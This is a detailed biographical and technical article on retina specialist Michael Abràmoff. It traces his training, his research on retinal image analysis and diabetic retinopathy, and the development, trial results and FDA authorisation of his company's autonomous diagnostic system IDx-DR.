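# Michael Abràmoff: retina specialist, image-analysis researcher and founder of IDx (Digital Diagnostics)

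## Training in medicine and computing, 1981 to 2003

Michael David Abràmoff (born Rotterdam, 1963) is a retina specialist and professor of ophthalmology at the University of Iowa. He founded Digital Diagnostics, formerly IDx. In 2018, the company's system for detecting diabetic eye disease became the first that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to diagnose without a physician reading the result. Abràmoff still sees patients one and a half days a week and spends nearly all his remaining working time on the company, according to McKeough's profile for the American Medical Association, *Using entrepreneurship, and AI, to expand access to care*.

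### Diabetic retinopathy and the software that looks for it

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. It affects both the small blood vessels and the nerve cells, and patients usually notice nothing in the early stages. It can cause diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the macula, the small central area of the retina used for reading and recognising faces. By the time the swelling blurs vision, some of the damage may be permanent.

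Treatment works best before that point. Medicine Iowa, the university's medical magazine, reported that finding and treating the disease early reduces the risk of blindness by 95 percent, while MedCity News (2018) reported that it prevents blindness in more than 90 percent of cases. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye examinations while they can still see well. Around 2018, fewer than half of American patients booked one, according to Medicine Iowa, and more than 24,000 people in the country lost their sight to the disease each year.

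Much of the difficulty is logistical. A diabetes patient's regular doctor already checks feet, kidneys and blood sugar, but has had to refer the patient to a specialist for a retinal exam. In a rural state, that specialist may be hours away.

A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the retina taken through the pupil. Assistive AI helps a physician read the photograph, for example by marking suspicious spots, but the physician still makes the diagnosis. Autonomous AI, in Abràmoff's usage, makes the diagnosis without a physician reviewing the result. MedCity News described the output of his system as "a directive, not a recommendation".

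The distinction between assistive and autonomous systems affects who can catch a mistake and where the test can take place, though the same algorithm could in principle do either job. An assistive system still needs a trained reader, so at best it saves that reader some time. An autonomous system needs no clinician to interpret images or results, so primary care providers can use it, as the American Academy of Ophthalmology noted of Abràmoff's system. However, nobody rechecks the photograph if the software gets it wrong.

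### From a software company to an eye clinic

The best early record of Abràmoff's training is the curriculum vitae at the end of the doctoral thesis he completed at Utrecht in September 2001. He wrote it himself, so it is not an independent source, but it deserves more trust than the biographies that appeared once he was well known. He wrote it nine years before he founded IDx, when most of the dates were recent and he had no diagnostic product to sell.

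Abràmoff set up a software company at 18, in about 1981. He later earned degrees in medicine (1988) and biomedical computer science (1989) from the University of Amsterdam. He published under the name M.D. Braamhof until 1990, so his earliest papers won't appear in a search for "Abràmoff".

In his curriculum vitae, Abràmoff also lists the Peter Reichertz Prize, which he dates to 1989. Reichertz, who died in 1987, was a professor of medical informatics and the first president of the European federation for that field. According to *Peter L. Reichertz Young Scientist Prize MIE2014* (2014), a presentation from a later congress of the federation, the prize goes to a young scientist who is first author of an outstanding paper and presents it well.

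He went from Amsterdam to Tokyo, to the neural networks laboratory at RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, and in the late 1980s they had just come back into fashion. Two later biographies, AIMed's *Michael D. Abramoff, MD, PhD* and OIS's *Michael Abramoff, MD, PhD*, call this stay a "postdoc" and date it to 1989–1990. He had no doctorate of any kind then, so "fellowship", the word he used in an interview with Retinal Physician, fits better. The dates are possible, since he finished his computer science degree in 1989 and was in Paris by 1991, but his job at Sony also has to fit somewhere. The two biographies use almost the same sentence about RIKEN, so they probably go back to one text and should count as one piece of evidence.

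Abràmoff was head of research at Prodix in Paris from 1991 to 1993. He then returned to medicine and received his medical doctorate in 1994, six years after his Amsterdam degree. His record probably has two medical dates because Dutch medical students of that period passed an academic examination first and qualified as physicians after their clinical rotations. He trained as an ophthalmologist in Utrecht, was certified in 1999 and took a staff post at the hospital of the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam.

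### Measuring how tissue moves behind the eye

Abràmoff's doctoral research was on the orbit, the bony socket that holds the eyeball along with its muscles, the optic nerve, fat and connective tissue. When the eye turns, much of this tissue moves with it, and disease can alter the movement. An ordinary scan shows where the tissue is, but Abràmoff wanted to measure how far and in what direction each part moved, and to find out whether these measurements were useful in treating patients.

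A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner recorded a sequence of images while the person's gaze changed direction, producing a short film of the inside of the orbit. The film had to be short because clinical scanning time is limited, and having few frames made it harder to analyse.

The next step was to extract motion from the film, and for this he used optical flow, a family of methods that infer movement from changes in brightness. They assume that a given piece of tissue keeps its brightness as it moves. If that holds, then for small movements

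∇I · **v** + ∂I/∂t = 0

Here I is the brightness of the image, ∇I is its spatial gradient (how steeply brightness changes across the image), **v** is the velocity of the tissue, and ∂I/∂t is the change in brightness over time at a fixed point. The equation means that any brightening or darkening at a point comes from the pattern moving past it.

In a flat image the velocity has two parts, u to the right and v upward, but each point gives only one equation. If the brightness at a pixel rises by 2 units per pixel to the right and 1 unit per pixel upward, and drops by 4 units from one frame to the next, the equation is 2u + v = 4. Movements of 2 pixels right and 0 up, 1 right and 2 up, and 0 right and 4 up all satisfy it, as do infinitely many others, so the true movement can't be determined from that pixel alone.

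Bruce Lucas and Takeo Kanade had published a way round this in 1981. Their method assumes that all the pixels in a small neighbourhood move together, so their equations share the same u and v. If a neighbouring pixel gives u + 3v = 7, the only movement that satisfies both equations is 1 pixel to the right and 2 upward. Real images are noisy, so a third pixel might give u + v = 3.2 instead of the 3 that this movement requires. The method then chooses the u and v that minimise the sum of squared errors across the neighbourhood, which for these three pixels is about 1.03 to the right and 2.00 upward.

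The method can still fail along a straight, even edge, where every pixel's gradient has the same direction. The second equation might then be 4u + 2v = 8, which is the first one doubled, so it adds no information. The neighbourhood therefore has to contain a corner or some texture. The assumption of shared movement is also doubtful where two tissues slide past each other, which is a real concern in an eye socket.

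Abràmoff had to find out which optical flow method worked best on short clinical films. For *Objective quantification of the motion of soft tissues in the orbit* (2000), he and his colleagues compared four algorithms. They tested them first on films of nine and 21 frames that simulated the rotation of an object imaged by MRI, then on scans of the same object as it turned by a controlled amount, and finally on films of the orbit. On the short simulated films and the films of controlled rotation, the Lucas-Kanade method was the most accurate and robust, with estimates within 20 percent of the true motion. According to the thesis, methods of this type, which use only first derivatives of brightness, are preferable because they are less affected by noise, by image cells that contain two tissues, and by tissue that moves too far between frames.

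Tissue in the orbit moved 0.05 to 0.25 mm for each degree of gaze. If this rate holds over a larger turn, looking 20 degrees to the side shifts the tissue by 1 to 5 mm. The upper figure is geometrically plausible because the surface of an eyeball with a 12 mm radius moves about 0.21 mm per degree. The researchers measured the 20 percent accuracy in tests where they knew the true motion, and they could not check it the same way in a living orbit.

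Tissue also moves toward and away from any flat slice, and a two-dimensional measurement misses this movement. Abramoff and Viergever (2002), in *Computation and visualization of three-dimensional soft tissue motion in the orbit*, extended the Lucas-Kanade method to volumes. Each point then has three unknown velocity components but only one equation, so the method needs at least three independent equations from the point's neighbourhood. They tested it on synthetic motion, on simulated motion of a scanned object, on an object that was physically rotated in the scanner, and on the human orbit, and judged it accurate enough to characterise how the orbit's tissues move. Much of the work went into making the results easy to read. In the two-dimensional study, colour showed the direction of movement and the strength of the colour showed its size, so that a doctor could see the whole field without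 a clutter of arrows.

The rest of the thesis covered clinical results. Abràmoff used motion measurements to propose an explanation for the persistent pain some patients have after a surgeon removes an eyeball. He also found that motion could help tell orbital tumours apart. In Graves disease, a thyroid disorder, the tissue behind the eyes can swell. The muscles that turn the eye run through pulleys of connective tissue, and he found these in the same position in Graves patients as in healthy people. Surgeons sometimes open the bony orbit to relieve the swelling, and some patients then have trouble moving their eyes. He found that the pulleys usually stayed in place after this operation, but in some patients they had shifted in patterns that matched the particular movement problem. He proposed these shifts as a new explanation for the problem.

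He argued more broadly from these findings that the soft tissues of the orbit are an organ in their own right, an "organ of gaze", which does not need the surrounding bone to work normally.

### Where later biographies differ from the thesis

None of this research involved the retina or machine learning. The Lucas-Kanade method solves equations separately for each film and does not learn from examples. Abràmoff's early connection with learning systems came through his stay at RIKEN.

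The introduction to the Retinal Physician interview describes his PhD as being in computer science. AIMed describes it as being in "image analysis", which is closer, but also names Jan Koenderink and Max Viergever as his advisors. The title page of the thesis lists Stilma, Viergever and Mourits as the supervisors. Koenderink, a Utrecht physicist known for his work on vision, was not a supervisor of record, though he may well have given advice.

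It is less clear where and when Abràmoff did his retina fellowship. Medicine Iowa reported that he did his doctorate during his residency and "a fellowship in vitreoretinal surgery" (surgery on the retina and the gel that fills the eye). AIMed and OIS also describe him as fellowship-trained, but none of the three gives a hospital or a year. Such fellowships normally follow certification. If his did, and it overlapped with his doctorate, it took place between 1999 and 2001, when he also moved to Amsterdam. There is little doubt that he operated on retinas, since he described doing so to Retinal Physician and told McKeough that he had since given up surgery and would need retraining to resume it.

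### The Utrecht clinic in 1997

Abràmoff traces his interest in automated screening to his residency. He told Medicine Iowa that in 1997 the eye clinic at Utrecht's university hospital was booking appointments six months ahead. Many of the diabetes patients he saw had nothing wrong with their eyes, while others came too late. One of the late arrivals, an artist, had permanent damage from diabetic macular edema. Abràmoff, who had a background in software, recalled thinking, "We need to use computers to make this better."

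Every healthy patient Abràmoff examined took an appointment that somebody with early disease could have used, so a cheap way to identify healthy patients would also shorten the wait for the sick. The University of Iowa (2022) gives much the same account, while Digital Diagnostics' *Founder Story* focuses mainly on the patients who came too late. Some senior ophthalmologists came to agree. Peter McDonnell, director of the Wilmer Eye Institute at Johns Hopkins, argued in a 2010 editorial, quoted by MedCity News, that it made no sense for specialists to spend time screening people who turn out to have no disease while so many others with diabetes went years without an examination.

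MedCity News sets the story in Amsterdam, where Abràmoff had studied and later worked, but this is probably a mistake, because he trained in ophthalmology in Utrecht, according to the thesis. A bigger reason for caution is that all the accounts trace back to Abràmoff himself, and the detailed ones date from about two decades after the event. His papers in IEEE's medical imaging journal in 2000 and 2002 were still about eye sockets. But by 2000 he had also begun working on retinal photographs and on EyeCheck, a web-based screening project in the Netherlands, so it is quite believable that the idea took hold in the late 1990s.

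In 2003 he moved to the University of Iowa as a research fellow. By then, Medicine Iowa reported, he was determined to build a device for primary care clinics. He reasoned that these clinics already screened diabetes patients for nerve damage and high blood pressure, so they might as well screen for retinopathy too.

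## Research and university career at Iowa

Biographies disagree about when Abràmoff arrived at Iowa, and some give 2002. The university's record supports a fellowship starting in 2003 and a faculty post starting in 2004. According to Medicine Iowa, that post was assistant professor of ophthalmology. His continuous research funding also began in 2004, according to OIS. The College of Engineering gave him a second appointment in 2005.

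He also worked at the veterans' hospital in Iowa City, and his papers from 2005, 2010 and 2017 list Veterans Affairs among his affiliations. He later became the Robert C. Watzke Professor of Ophthalmology and Visual Sciences, though neither OIS nor McKeough gives the year. He still held the professorship in 2026, along with his engineering appointment, and was also executive chairman of his company. He told McKeough that he had slowly gone from combining patient care with research to combining it with his work at the company.

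### Screening over the web

Abràmoff's screening work at first relied on people to read retinal images. In 2000 and 2001, while on the faculty of the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, he developed a web system that let a family doctor's practice photograph a patient's retinas and send the pictures to an ophthalmologist elsewhere (Abràmoff and Russell, 2006, *Improving Diabetic Eye Care*). The Dutch project EyeCheck used this system.

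Abramoff and Suttorp-Schulten (2005), in *Web-based screening for diabetic retinopathy in a primary care population*, reported on 1,676 Dutch patients with diabetes who joined the screening during 2003 and had no known retinopathy or earlier screening by an ophthalmologist. Two ophthalmologists read the photographs independently and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum). The photographs of 12 percent of patients were too poor to read. Of the remaining patients, 10.4 percent had suspected retinopathy, so each specialist read nearly 1,500 usable sets of photographs to find about 150 possible cases.

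High agreement doesn't prove that the readers were right, since both looked at the same photographs and could miss the same things. Abràmoff and Russell conceded that screening by camera and internet would probably miss more treatable disease than an office examination. They still defended the approach because the patients they had in mind would otherwise get no examination.

By 2006 EyeCheck was serving more than 15,000 patients a year, and a sister project had cameras in 11 clinics across Iowa. Retina specialists at the university logged in each morning before clinic and reviewed the photographs one by one. Most of the photographs were normal, and a program could set those aside. Abràmoff already had patent applications for automated diagnosis.

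### How the early software read a photograph

The first visible sign of diabetic retinopathy is usually a microaneurysm, a small bulge in a capillary. Capillaries are normally too thin to show in a fundus photograph, so a microaneurysm appears as an isolated red dot between the larger vessels. Haemorrhages are also red but usually bigger. Leaking vessels leave bright deposits called exudates, and damaged nerve fibres can form pale patches called cotton-wool spots.

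Screening software of this period first checked whether a photograph was good enough to analyse. If it wasn't, a human reader took over (Niemeijer, van Ginneken and colleagues, *Retinopathy Online Challenge*, 2010). Meindert Niemeijer, an image-analysis researcher who worked with Abràmoff in both Utrecht and Iowa, had led the work on a detector for red lesions, described in *Automatic detection of red lesions in digital color fundus photographs* (2005). The detector learned from example pixels how vessels and red lesions differ from the background. In a new photograph, it marked every pixel of either kind, then deleted anything long and connected, which was almost certainly a vessel, leaving only separate red spots. A lesion touching a vessel could be deleted along with it.

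Many of the remaining spots were pigment, scraps of vessel or noise. The program measured each spot's colour, shape and brightness, and a second classifier, trained on spots that people had labelled, estimated how likely each one was to be a real lesion. *Automated detection and differentiation of drusen, exudates, and cotton-wool spots* (2007) describes a similar system that the researchers built for bright lesions, using photographs from 300 patients, 100 of whom had such lesions. The system also had to recognise drusen, pale deposits that come with age and macular degeneration and don't indicate diabetic disease.

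The last step, turning all these probabilities into one score for the patient, is harder than it looks. Suppose a patient has 20 spots, each with a 5 percent chance of being a real lesion. A program that takes the highest probability gives a score of 0.05. One that treats the spots as independent, and calculates the chance that at least one is real, gives

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The first rule ignores weak evidence even as it accumulates, while the second can misclassify a grainy photograph full of specks as diseased. Niemeijer, Abràmoff and van Ginneken published a separate paper on this problem in 2009 and found that including lesions other than microaneurysms improved detection.

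In a 2008 evaluation, the whole system flagged 84 percent of patients who needed a referral (its sensitivity) and cleared 64 percent of those who didn't (its specificity), according to the review *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases*.

### The Retinopathy Online Challenge and the 2010 comparison

Other groups had also built detectors, but each had tested its detector only on its own photographs, so nobody could tell which worked best. Abràmoff told 20/20 Magazine that many computer scientists had good ideas about images but no link to clinicians who could help test them. In February 2008 he, Niemeijer and van Ginneken announced a public competition, the Retinopathy Online Challenge, to find microaneurysms in photographs from a screening programme.

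Four Iowa retina experts marked 100 photographs. The organisers released 50 with the experts' marks for training and 50 without them for testing. For the test set, they picked one expert at random to serve as the human competitor, and counted a spot as a microaneurysm only if at least two of the other three had called it one. That left 343 microaneurysms among 1,614 marked objects. Each entry's score was its sensitivity averaged over several fixed rates of false alarms per photograph.

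Twenty-six groups downloaded the data and six submitted results on time, though one of the six later asked to be left out of the published comparison. The organisers left out their own detector because of the conflict of interest. Latim, a team from Brest in France, won. Its program filtered out the finest detail (mostly noise) and the most gradual changes in brightness (mostly uneven lighting), then compared each part of the photograph with a template of a round, blurred dot in several sizes.

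The human expert still beat every program overall, despite finding fewer than 20 percent of the faintest microaneurysms. A further test measured only how well the expert and the programs could tell whether a photograph contained any microaneurysms. It was scored by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with microaneurysms scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The expert reached 0.96, so a reader can miss many individual microaneurysms and still pick out the right photographs. Latim dropped to third place on this test, but only ten of the photographs had no microaneurysms, so the ranking is not very reliable.

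Gwénolé Quellec, a member of the winning team, then moved to Iowa. He, Abràmoff, Niemeijer and other researchers compared the winning algorithm with the one EyeCheck used, on a far larger sample. For *Automated early detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2010), Abràmoff, Reinhardt and colleagues ran both programs on photographs from 16,670 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The reference standard was the judgement of one retinal expert, who judged that 793 of these people had more than minimal disease.

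| | EyeCheck algorithm | Challenge winner |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.839 | 0.821 |
| Specificity at 90% sensitivity | 47.7% | 43.6% |

The difference in AUC was not statistically significant, and combining the two programs raised the AUC only to 0.86. At 90 percent sensitivity, the EyeCheck algorithm would detect the disease in about 714 of the 793 patients who had it and miss 79. It would also flag some 8,300 people whom the expert had cleared, so only about one in 13 flagged patients would have the disease. A clinic using the algorithm could skip a little under half of the reading.

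Abràmoff and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had reached the limit set by the variation in a human reader's own judgements. This conclusion holds only when performance is measured against a single expert's opinion. That measure counts a program as wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the expert, and the study could not separate those cases from real mistakes.

### What deep learning changed

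By 2013 the software had become the Iowa Detection Program. In *Automated analysis of retinal images for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2013), Abràmoff, Folk and colleagues compared it with the consensus of three retina specialists and found an AUC of 0.937. The program's sensitivity was 96.8 percent. Before conferring, the specialists had sensitivities of 80, 71 and 91 percent against the consensus they later reached. Their specificities were 95 percent or higher, but the program's was 59.4 percent, meaning it wrongly flagged about 41 of every 100 people without referable disease.

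Until then, researchers had decided what the program should measure about each spot, a step that deep learning removes. A convolutional neural network passes the image through many layers of small filters, and training adjusts the filters until the output matches the labels, so the network learns which patterns matter. In *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset* (2016), Abràmoff, Lou and colleagues tested a version with such networks on photographs from 874 people. Sensitivity stayed at 96.8 percent while specificity rose to 87 percent, cutting false alarms from about 41 to 13 per 100 negative cases.

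Like the old version, the new one used separate detectors for different kinds of lesion and then combined their results. Verbraak, Abràmoff and colleagues therefore call a later European version a "hybrid" device in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Device for the Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the same year as the new version, Gulshan and colleagues at Google instead trained a network on 128,175 photographs to grade the whole image directly. An advantage of the hybrid design is that a developer can check whether each detector finds the kind of lesion it is meant to find.

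### Does nerve damage come first?

Abràmoff's other main line of research at Iowa concerned damage that this software cannot detect. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to show the layers of the retina in cross-section. The innermost layers contain nerve cells called ganglion cells and the fibres that carry their signals to the brain. Abràmoff worked with the Iowa engineers Mona Garvin and Milan Sonka on software to measure how thick these layers are.

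Their method treats the boundary between two layers as a surface with one depth, z, at each position (x, y) in the scan. Every possible depth has a cost, c, which is low where the brightness changes as it should at that boundary. The program looks for the surface that minimises

Σ c(x, y, z(x, y)), subject to |z(x, y) − z(x′, y′)| ≤ Δ

for all neighbouring positions, where Δ is the largest step allowed between them. Say the strongest edges in three neighbouring columns lie at depths of 40, 41 and 58 pixels, and Δ is 2. The surface can't jump from 41 to 58, so it will probably settle on a weaker edge near 42. Averaging over many positions then gives a precise mean thickness. Lynch and Abràmoff (2017), in *Diabetic retinopathy is a neurodegenerative disorder*, put the smallest measurable change at under 0.25 micrometres (µm), although clinical scanners resolve only 5 to 8 µm in depth.

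Doctors have long taught that diabetes first damages the retina's small blood vessels, and that this damage then harms nerve cells. Abràmoff was senior author of *Retinal neurodegeneration may precede microvascular changes characteristic of diabetic retinopathy* (Sohn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2016), which tested whether the damage occurs in that order, using patients, donated eyes and mice.

The patients were 45 people with type 1 diabetes in Amsterdam, with an average age of 31. At the start, 21 had no retinopathy and 24 had minimal retinopathy. The nerve fibre layer thinned by 0.25 µm a year, and the ganglion cell layer, measured together with the layer beneath it, thinned by 0.29 µm a year. An earlier study by the group had found losses of 0.133 and 0.149 µm a year in people without diabetes. The thinning did not depend on average blood sugar or on whether retinopathy was present or getting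 worse. The ganglion cell measurement fell in a ring close to the centre of vision but not in the ring outside it.

In the donated eyes, the nerve fibre layer averaged 17.3 µm thick in five people with diabetes and 30.4 µm in five without, while capillary density was similar. The patients' rate of loss can't explain this difference, since losing 13 µm at 0.25 µm a year would take 52 years. However, the samples came from a different part of the retina, and each group had only five eyes.

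The mouse experiments are the best evidence of which damage came first, because the researchers knew when the diabetes began. Six weeks after they induced diabetes with a drug, the inner layers of the retina were already 1.57 µm thinner than in healthy mice. The vessels showed no loss of pericytes, the supporting cells whose disappearance is the earliest accepted sign of vessel damage. By 20 weeks the difference had grown to 2.53 µm. Mice with inherited diabetes also showed thinning, so the drug was not simply poisoning the retina. At 20 weeks, pericyte density in the innermost layers was 0.74 in diabetic mice and 0.90 in healthy ones. That difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.063) with eight animals in each group, so a larger experiment might well have found vessel damage.

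The human evidence on which damage came first is weaker. More than half of the patients already had visible vessel damage when the study began, and the researchers did not perform angiography, which can reveal blocked capillaries. Sohn and colleagues replied that even small blocked areas usually come with microaneurysms or haemorrhages that a photograph would show.

Lynch and Abràmoff also compared the loss over 10 to 20 years with severe glaucoma, which makes the damage sound worse than their own figures support. The two layers together lost 0.54 µm a year, or 5.4 µm in a decade, but people without diabetes lose about 2.8 µm in that time, so diabetes accounts for roughly 2.6 µm. They give the difference between early and severe glaucoma as 6 to 16 µm.

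In the University of Iowa's *Finding shows sequence of events is opposite of what was long believed*, Abràmoff said without qualification that "the nerve damage actually does come first". A year later he and Lynch were more cautious. Although their title was a flat statement, they called the evidence circumstantial and presented the idea as a hypothesis. They argued that vessel damage can't cause the nerve damage if it comes later, and that the two aren't independent, because in earlier studies by another group, patches of retina with delayed electrical responses were much more likely to develop retinopathy within a year. By their reasoning, that leaves nerve damage as a cause of vessel damage. But one of those studies had only 11 patients, all of whom already had retinopathy, and anything that harms nerves and vessels in the same patch at different speeds would produce the same pattern.

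Later researchers mostly accept that nerve damage starts early but disagree about whether it starts first. *Diabetes-Driven Retinal Neurodegeneration*, a 2025 review, presents neurodegeneration as the first stage of the disease. Sachdeva (2021), in *Retinal Neurodegeneration in Diabetes*, accepts that thinning and loss of visual function can precede visible retinopathy, but points out that better imaging has found changes in the vessels at those stages too. This considerably weakens the case that nerve damage comes first, because in the 2016 patients "first" meant only that it came before any damage visible in a fundus photograph. *Evaluation of Early Retinal Nerve Injury in Type 2 Diabetes Patients* (2020) describes the order as undetermined.

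Some of the support is also weaker than it looks. *Can continuous glucose monitoring-derived glycemic variability predict retinal neurodegeneration earlier than HbA1c* cites the 2016 study as strong evidence and says the 45 patients had normal capillary density while their nerve layers thinned, but Sohn and colleagues measured capillary density only in the donated eyes. The evidence for early nerve damage in diabetes is good, but nobody has shown that this damage causes retinopathy.

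### ImageJ, honours and publications

Abràmoff was an early contributor to ImageJ, a free program that scientists use to measure and process images. In his thesis, he credits the program to Wayne Rasband of the US National Institutes of Health and describes two add-ons he wrote himself: VolumeJ, which displays three-dimensional scans, and FlowJ, which calculates optical flow. He later co-wrote a highly cited 2004 article about ImageJ, which probably helped to link his name with the program. OIS describes him as "one of the original developers" of ImageJ, which contradicts the account in his thesis.

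The University of Iowa College of Engineering's *Articles from December 2019* announced on 4 December 2019 that Abràmoff had been elected a Fellow of the IEEE, the international society of electrical and electronics engineers, for his contributions to artificial intelligence. He is also a Gold Fellow of ARVO, the Association for Research in Vision and Ophthalmology, according to OIS, which doesn't give a year or reason.

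OIS credits him with over 300 peer-reviewed publications, more than 35,000 citations and 17 patents in an undated biography. In December 2025 dblp, a computer science database that leaves out most medical journals, listed 52 journal articles and 56 conference papers. *Overview of global publications on machine learning in diabetic retinopathy*, a survey of work from 2011 to 2021, ranked his 2016 deep-learning paper fourth in its field by citations per year, with 58.3. The Google paper came first, with 368.3.

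## Founding IDx and bringing its diagnostic system into clinics

Abràmoff at first expected to publish his research and license his screening software to a healthcare company, according to Digital Diagnostics' *The Past, Present and Future of Autonomous AI*, a summary of his 2024 interview with Retina Times. New drugs have a known route through the FDA to hospitals and pharmacies, but diagnostic AI had none, and he decided that existing companies would not build one. Innovation Iowa's *Coralville startup becomes the first FDA-authorized artificial intelligence diagnostics system* reports that he had thought other people would put his science to use if he did it well and published it, but "that never happened".

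Both explanations are his own and date from years later, but they are consistent with each other. Starting a company was also a smaller step for him than for most professors, because he had already helped start two others, EyeCheck and i-Optics, as he said in Retinal Physician's *Conversations in Retina*.

Most sources date IDx to 2010, though an October 2017 newspaper report puts the founding in 2012. Medicine Iowa reported that Abràmoff launched it as president with several unnamed colleagues from the ophthalmology department. Gary Seamans, a business executive with an Iowa engineering degree, joined in late 2011 (Neyens, 2018, *Coralville based IDx LLC aims to change health care delivery*) and ran the company as chairman and chief executive. Abràmoff told Retinal Physician that he had never had a real business mentor before Seamans.

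The research was licensed after all, to Abràmoff's own company, IDx. By October 2017, IDx had exclusive licences from the University of Iowa to 17 patents and patent applications (Miller, 2017, *University of Iowa researcher paves way in artificial intelligence diagnoses*). The University of Iowa Research Foundation, which handles the university's inventions, supported IDx in return for royalties and a share of the company. The university therefore gains when IDx does well, which is a reason to read the university's articles about Abràmoff with some care. The company and the research behind it had also received about $7 million in National Institutes of Health grants, and angel investors had put in about $22 million.

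### How a clinic uses IDx-DR

The company's first product, IDx-DR, needs a retinal camera, an ordinary Windows computer and an internet connection. A technician or a member of the desk staff can operate it. In the trial that led to FDA authorisation, the operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and one on the macula. The computer sends all four to the company's server, which first checks focus, colour, exposure and whether the right part of the retina is in view. If the photographs fail these checks, the operator retakes them. After three failed attempts, the patient gets drops to widen the pupils, and the operator can try three more times.

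Once the photographs pass, the software's lesion detectors analyse them, and the clinic receives one of two results, according to *FDA Permits Marketing of AI-based Device to Detect Certain Diabetes-related Eye Problems* (2018), Drug Discovery and Development's reprint of the FDA's press release. A patient found to have more than mild retinopathy should see an eye specialist, and one with a negative result should be tested again in 12 months. A patient whose photographs still fail after the drops should also see a specialist, because whatever spoils the picture, such as a cataract, may need treatment.

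Abràmoff told The Gazette that the exam takes about 10 minutes, but it must take longer for some patients. In the trial, nearly a quarter of patients needed drops, and the protocol allowed up to 30 minutes for the drops to work.

IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The FDA excluded pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress very quickly, and people with symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters. The system does not detect other eye diseases such as glaucoma, so a negative result doesn't replace a full eye examination.

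### The 2017 trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on people with diabetes at 10 US primary care sites. Between January and July 2017, they enrolled 900 participants with no known retinopathy. Partway through, they began seeking out people with high blood sugar to have enough cases of disease to measure sensitivity.

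After the clinic's own staff had run IDx-DR, a certified photographer took a second set of photographs, which were stereoscopic and covered more than twice as much of the retina. The photographer also made an OCT scan of the macula. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which had graded many of the field's major trials, classified the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's output. This was a far harder test than Abràmoff's earlier studies, in which the experts had judged the same photographs as the program.

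The target condition was more than mild retinopathy, defined as level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or macular edema, in at least one eye. The main analysis used only the photographs to decide who had it.

| | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

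The paper describes both targets as exceeded, and the estimates did exceed them. But the trial tested sensitivity against a threshold of 75 percent, and the confidence interval extends below 82 percent, so the trial did not establish that true sensitivity is above 85 percent.

Both results include a statistical correction. In raw numbers, IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. These 819 participants had both a reading-centre grade and a result from the software. Another 33 had a grade but no usable photographs, so 96.1 percent of graded participants had usable images. The FDA's summary of the trial, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives the number without usable photographs as 33 in one place and 38 in another, but using 38 would lower the share only to 95.6 percent.

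Most of the 25 missed cases were at the mild end. The software flagged everyone at level 43 or above, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, in which fragile new vessels grow. It did less well with swelling that only the OCT scan could measure reliably, missing three of the 19 people whose scans showed edema at the centre of the macula. The human readers did worse, recognising only six of the 19 from the photographs.

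Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients and gets a result for each. The paper calls the trial's rate of disease, about 24 percent, representative of Americans with diabetes, but the search for people with high blood sugar had pushed it up. Among the 500 analysed participants who joined without that selection, 97 had the disease, or 19 percent. With a rate of 20 percent:

- 200 patients have the disease, of whom IDx-DR flags 174 and misses 26.
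- 800 do not, of whom it clears 726 and wrongly flags 74.

The clinic refers 248 people instead of 1,000, and 70 percent of them have the disease. About one in 29 of the people it sends home also has it. To get 1,000 results, the clinic would have to photograph about 1,040 people and refer the other 40 without a reading. If only 10 percent of patients had the disease, the software would miss 13 and wrongly flag 84, so about half the referrals would be false alarms. Even at the 5 percent rate in Abràmoff's 2010 comparison of algorithms, about one in three flagged patients would have the disease, compared with one in 13 for the program he used then.

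The FDA accepted the missed cases partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and patients will be tested again. In a separate study, 24 people each went through the whole procedure 10 times with different operators and cameras, and 23 of them got the same result every time. Repeating the test right away would therefore probably not catch a missed case. The software would probably find it only once the damage was easier to see.

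IDx paid for the trial, and its founder, Abràmoff, was the paper's first author. He and his co-authors designed the study with advice from the FDA. To limit the company's influence, a contract research firm managed the data, and another firm locked the software beforehand and denied IDx access to it and to the results until the trial ended. These were good protections against tampering, but they didn't make the trial independent. The European accuracy study by Verbraak and colleagues wasn't independent either, because Abràmoff was a co-author. The FDA's review was an outside check, but it relied on the company's data. Researchers can request the trial data, but the source code remains closed. A test run by people with no stake in IDx, on patients the company didn't help recruit, would add more than another company trial.

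### Authorisation in Europe and the United States

IDx-DR had been on sale in Europe long before this trial. According to Medicine Iowa, it was approved for marketing there in 2013, three years before Abràmoff published the version with neural networks. He told Miller that by October 2017 IDx-DR was testing about 45,000 Europeans a year.

In the United States, IDx used the De Novo route, the FDA's process for authorising new types of device with no approved predecessor. The FDA had also designated IDx-DR a "breakthrough device", which brought closer guidance and a faster review. The University of Iowa (2018) published the announcement of this designation on 5 February.

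The FDA's summary dates the company's request to 12 January, and its record and press release both date the decision to 11 April 2018, so the review took three months. Secondary sources give later dates. Medicine Iowa puts the request in February, and University of Iowa Research Park (2018) reported on 13 April that the decision had come "today".

The FDA described the device more modestly than most later accounts did. It authorised a device that gives a "screening decision" and required a warning that the output is "a screening diagnosis only". A physician must still order the test, and a specialist examines anyone the device flags.

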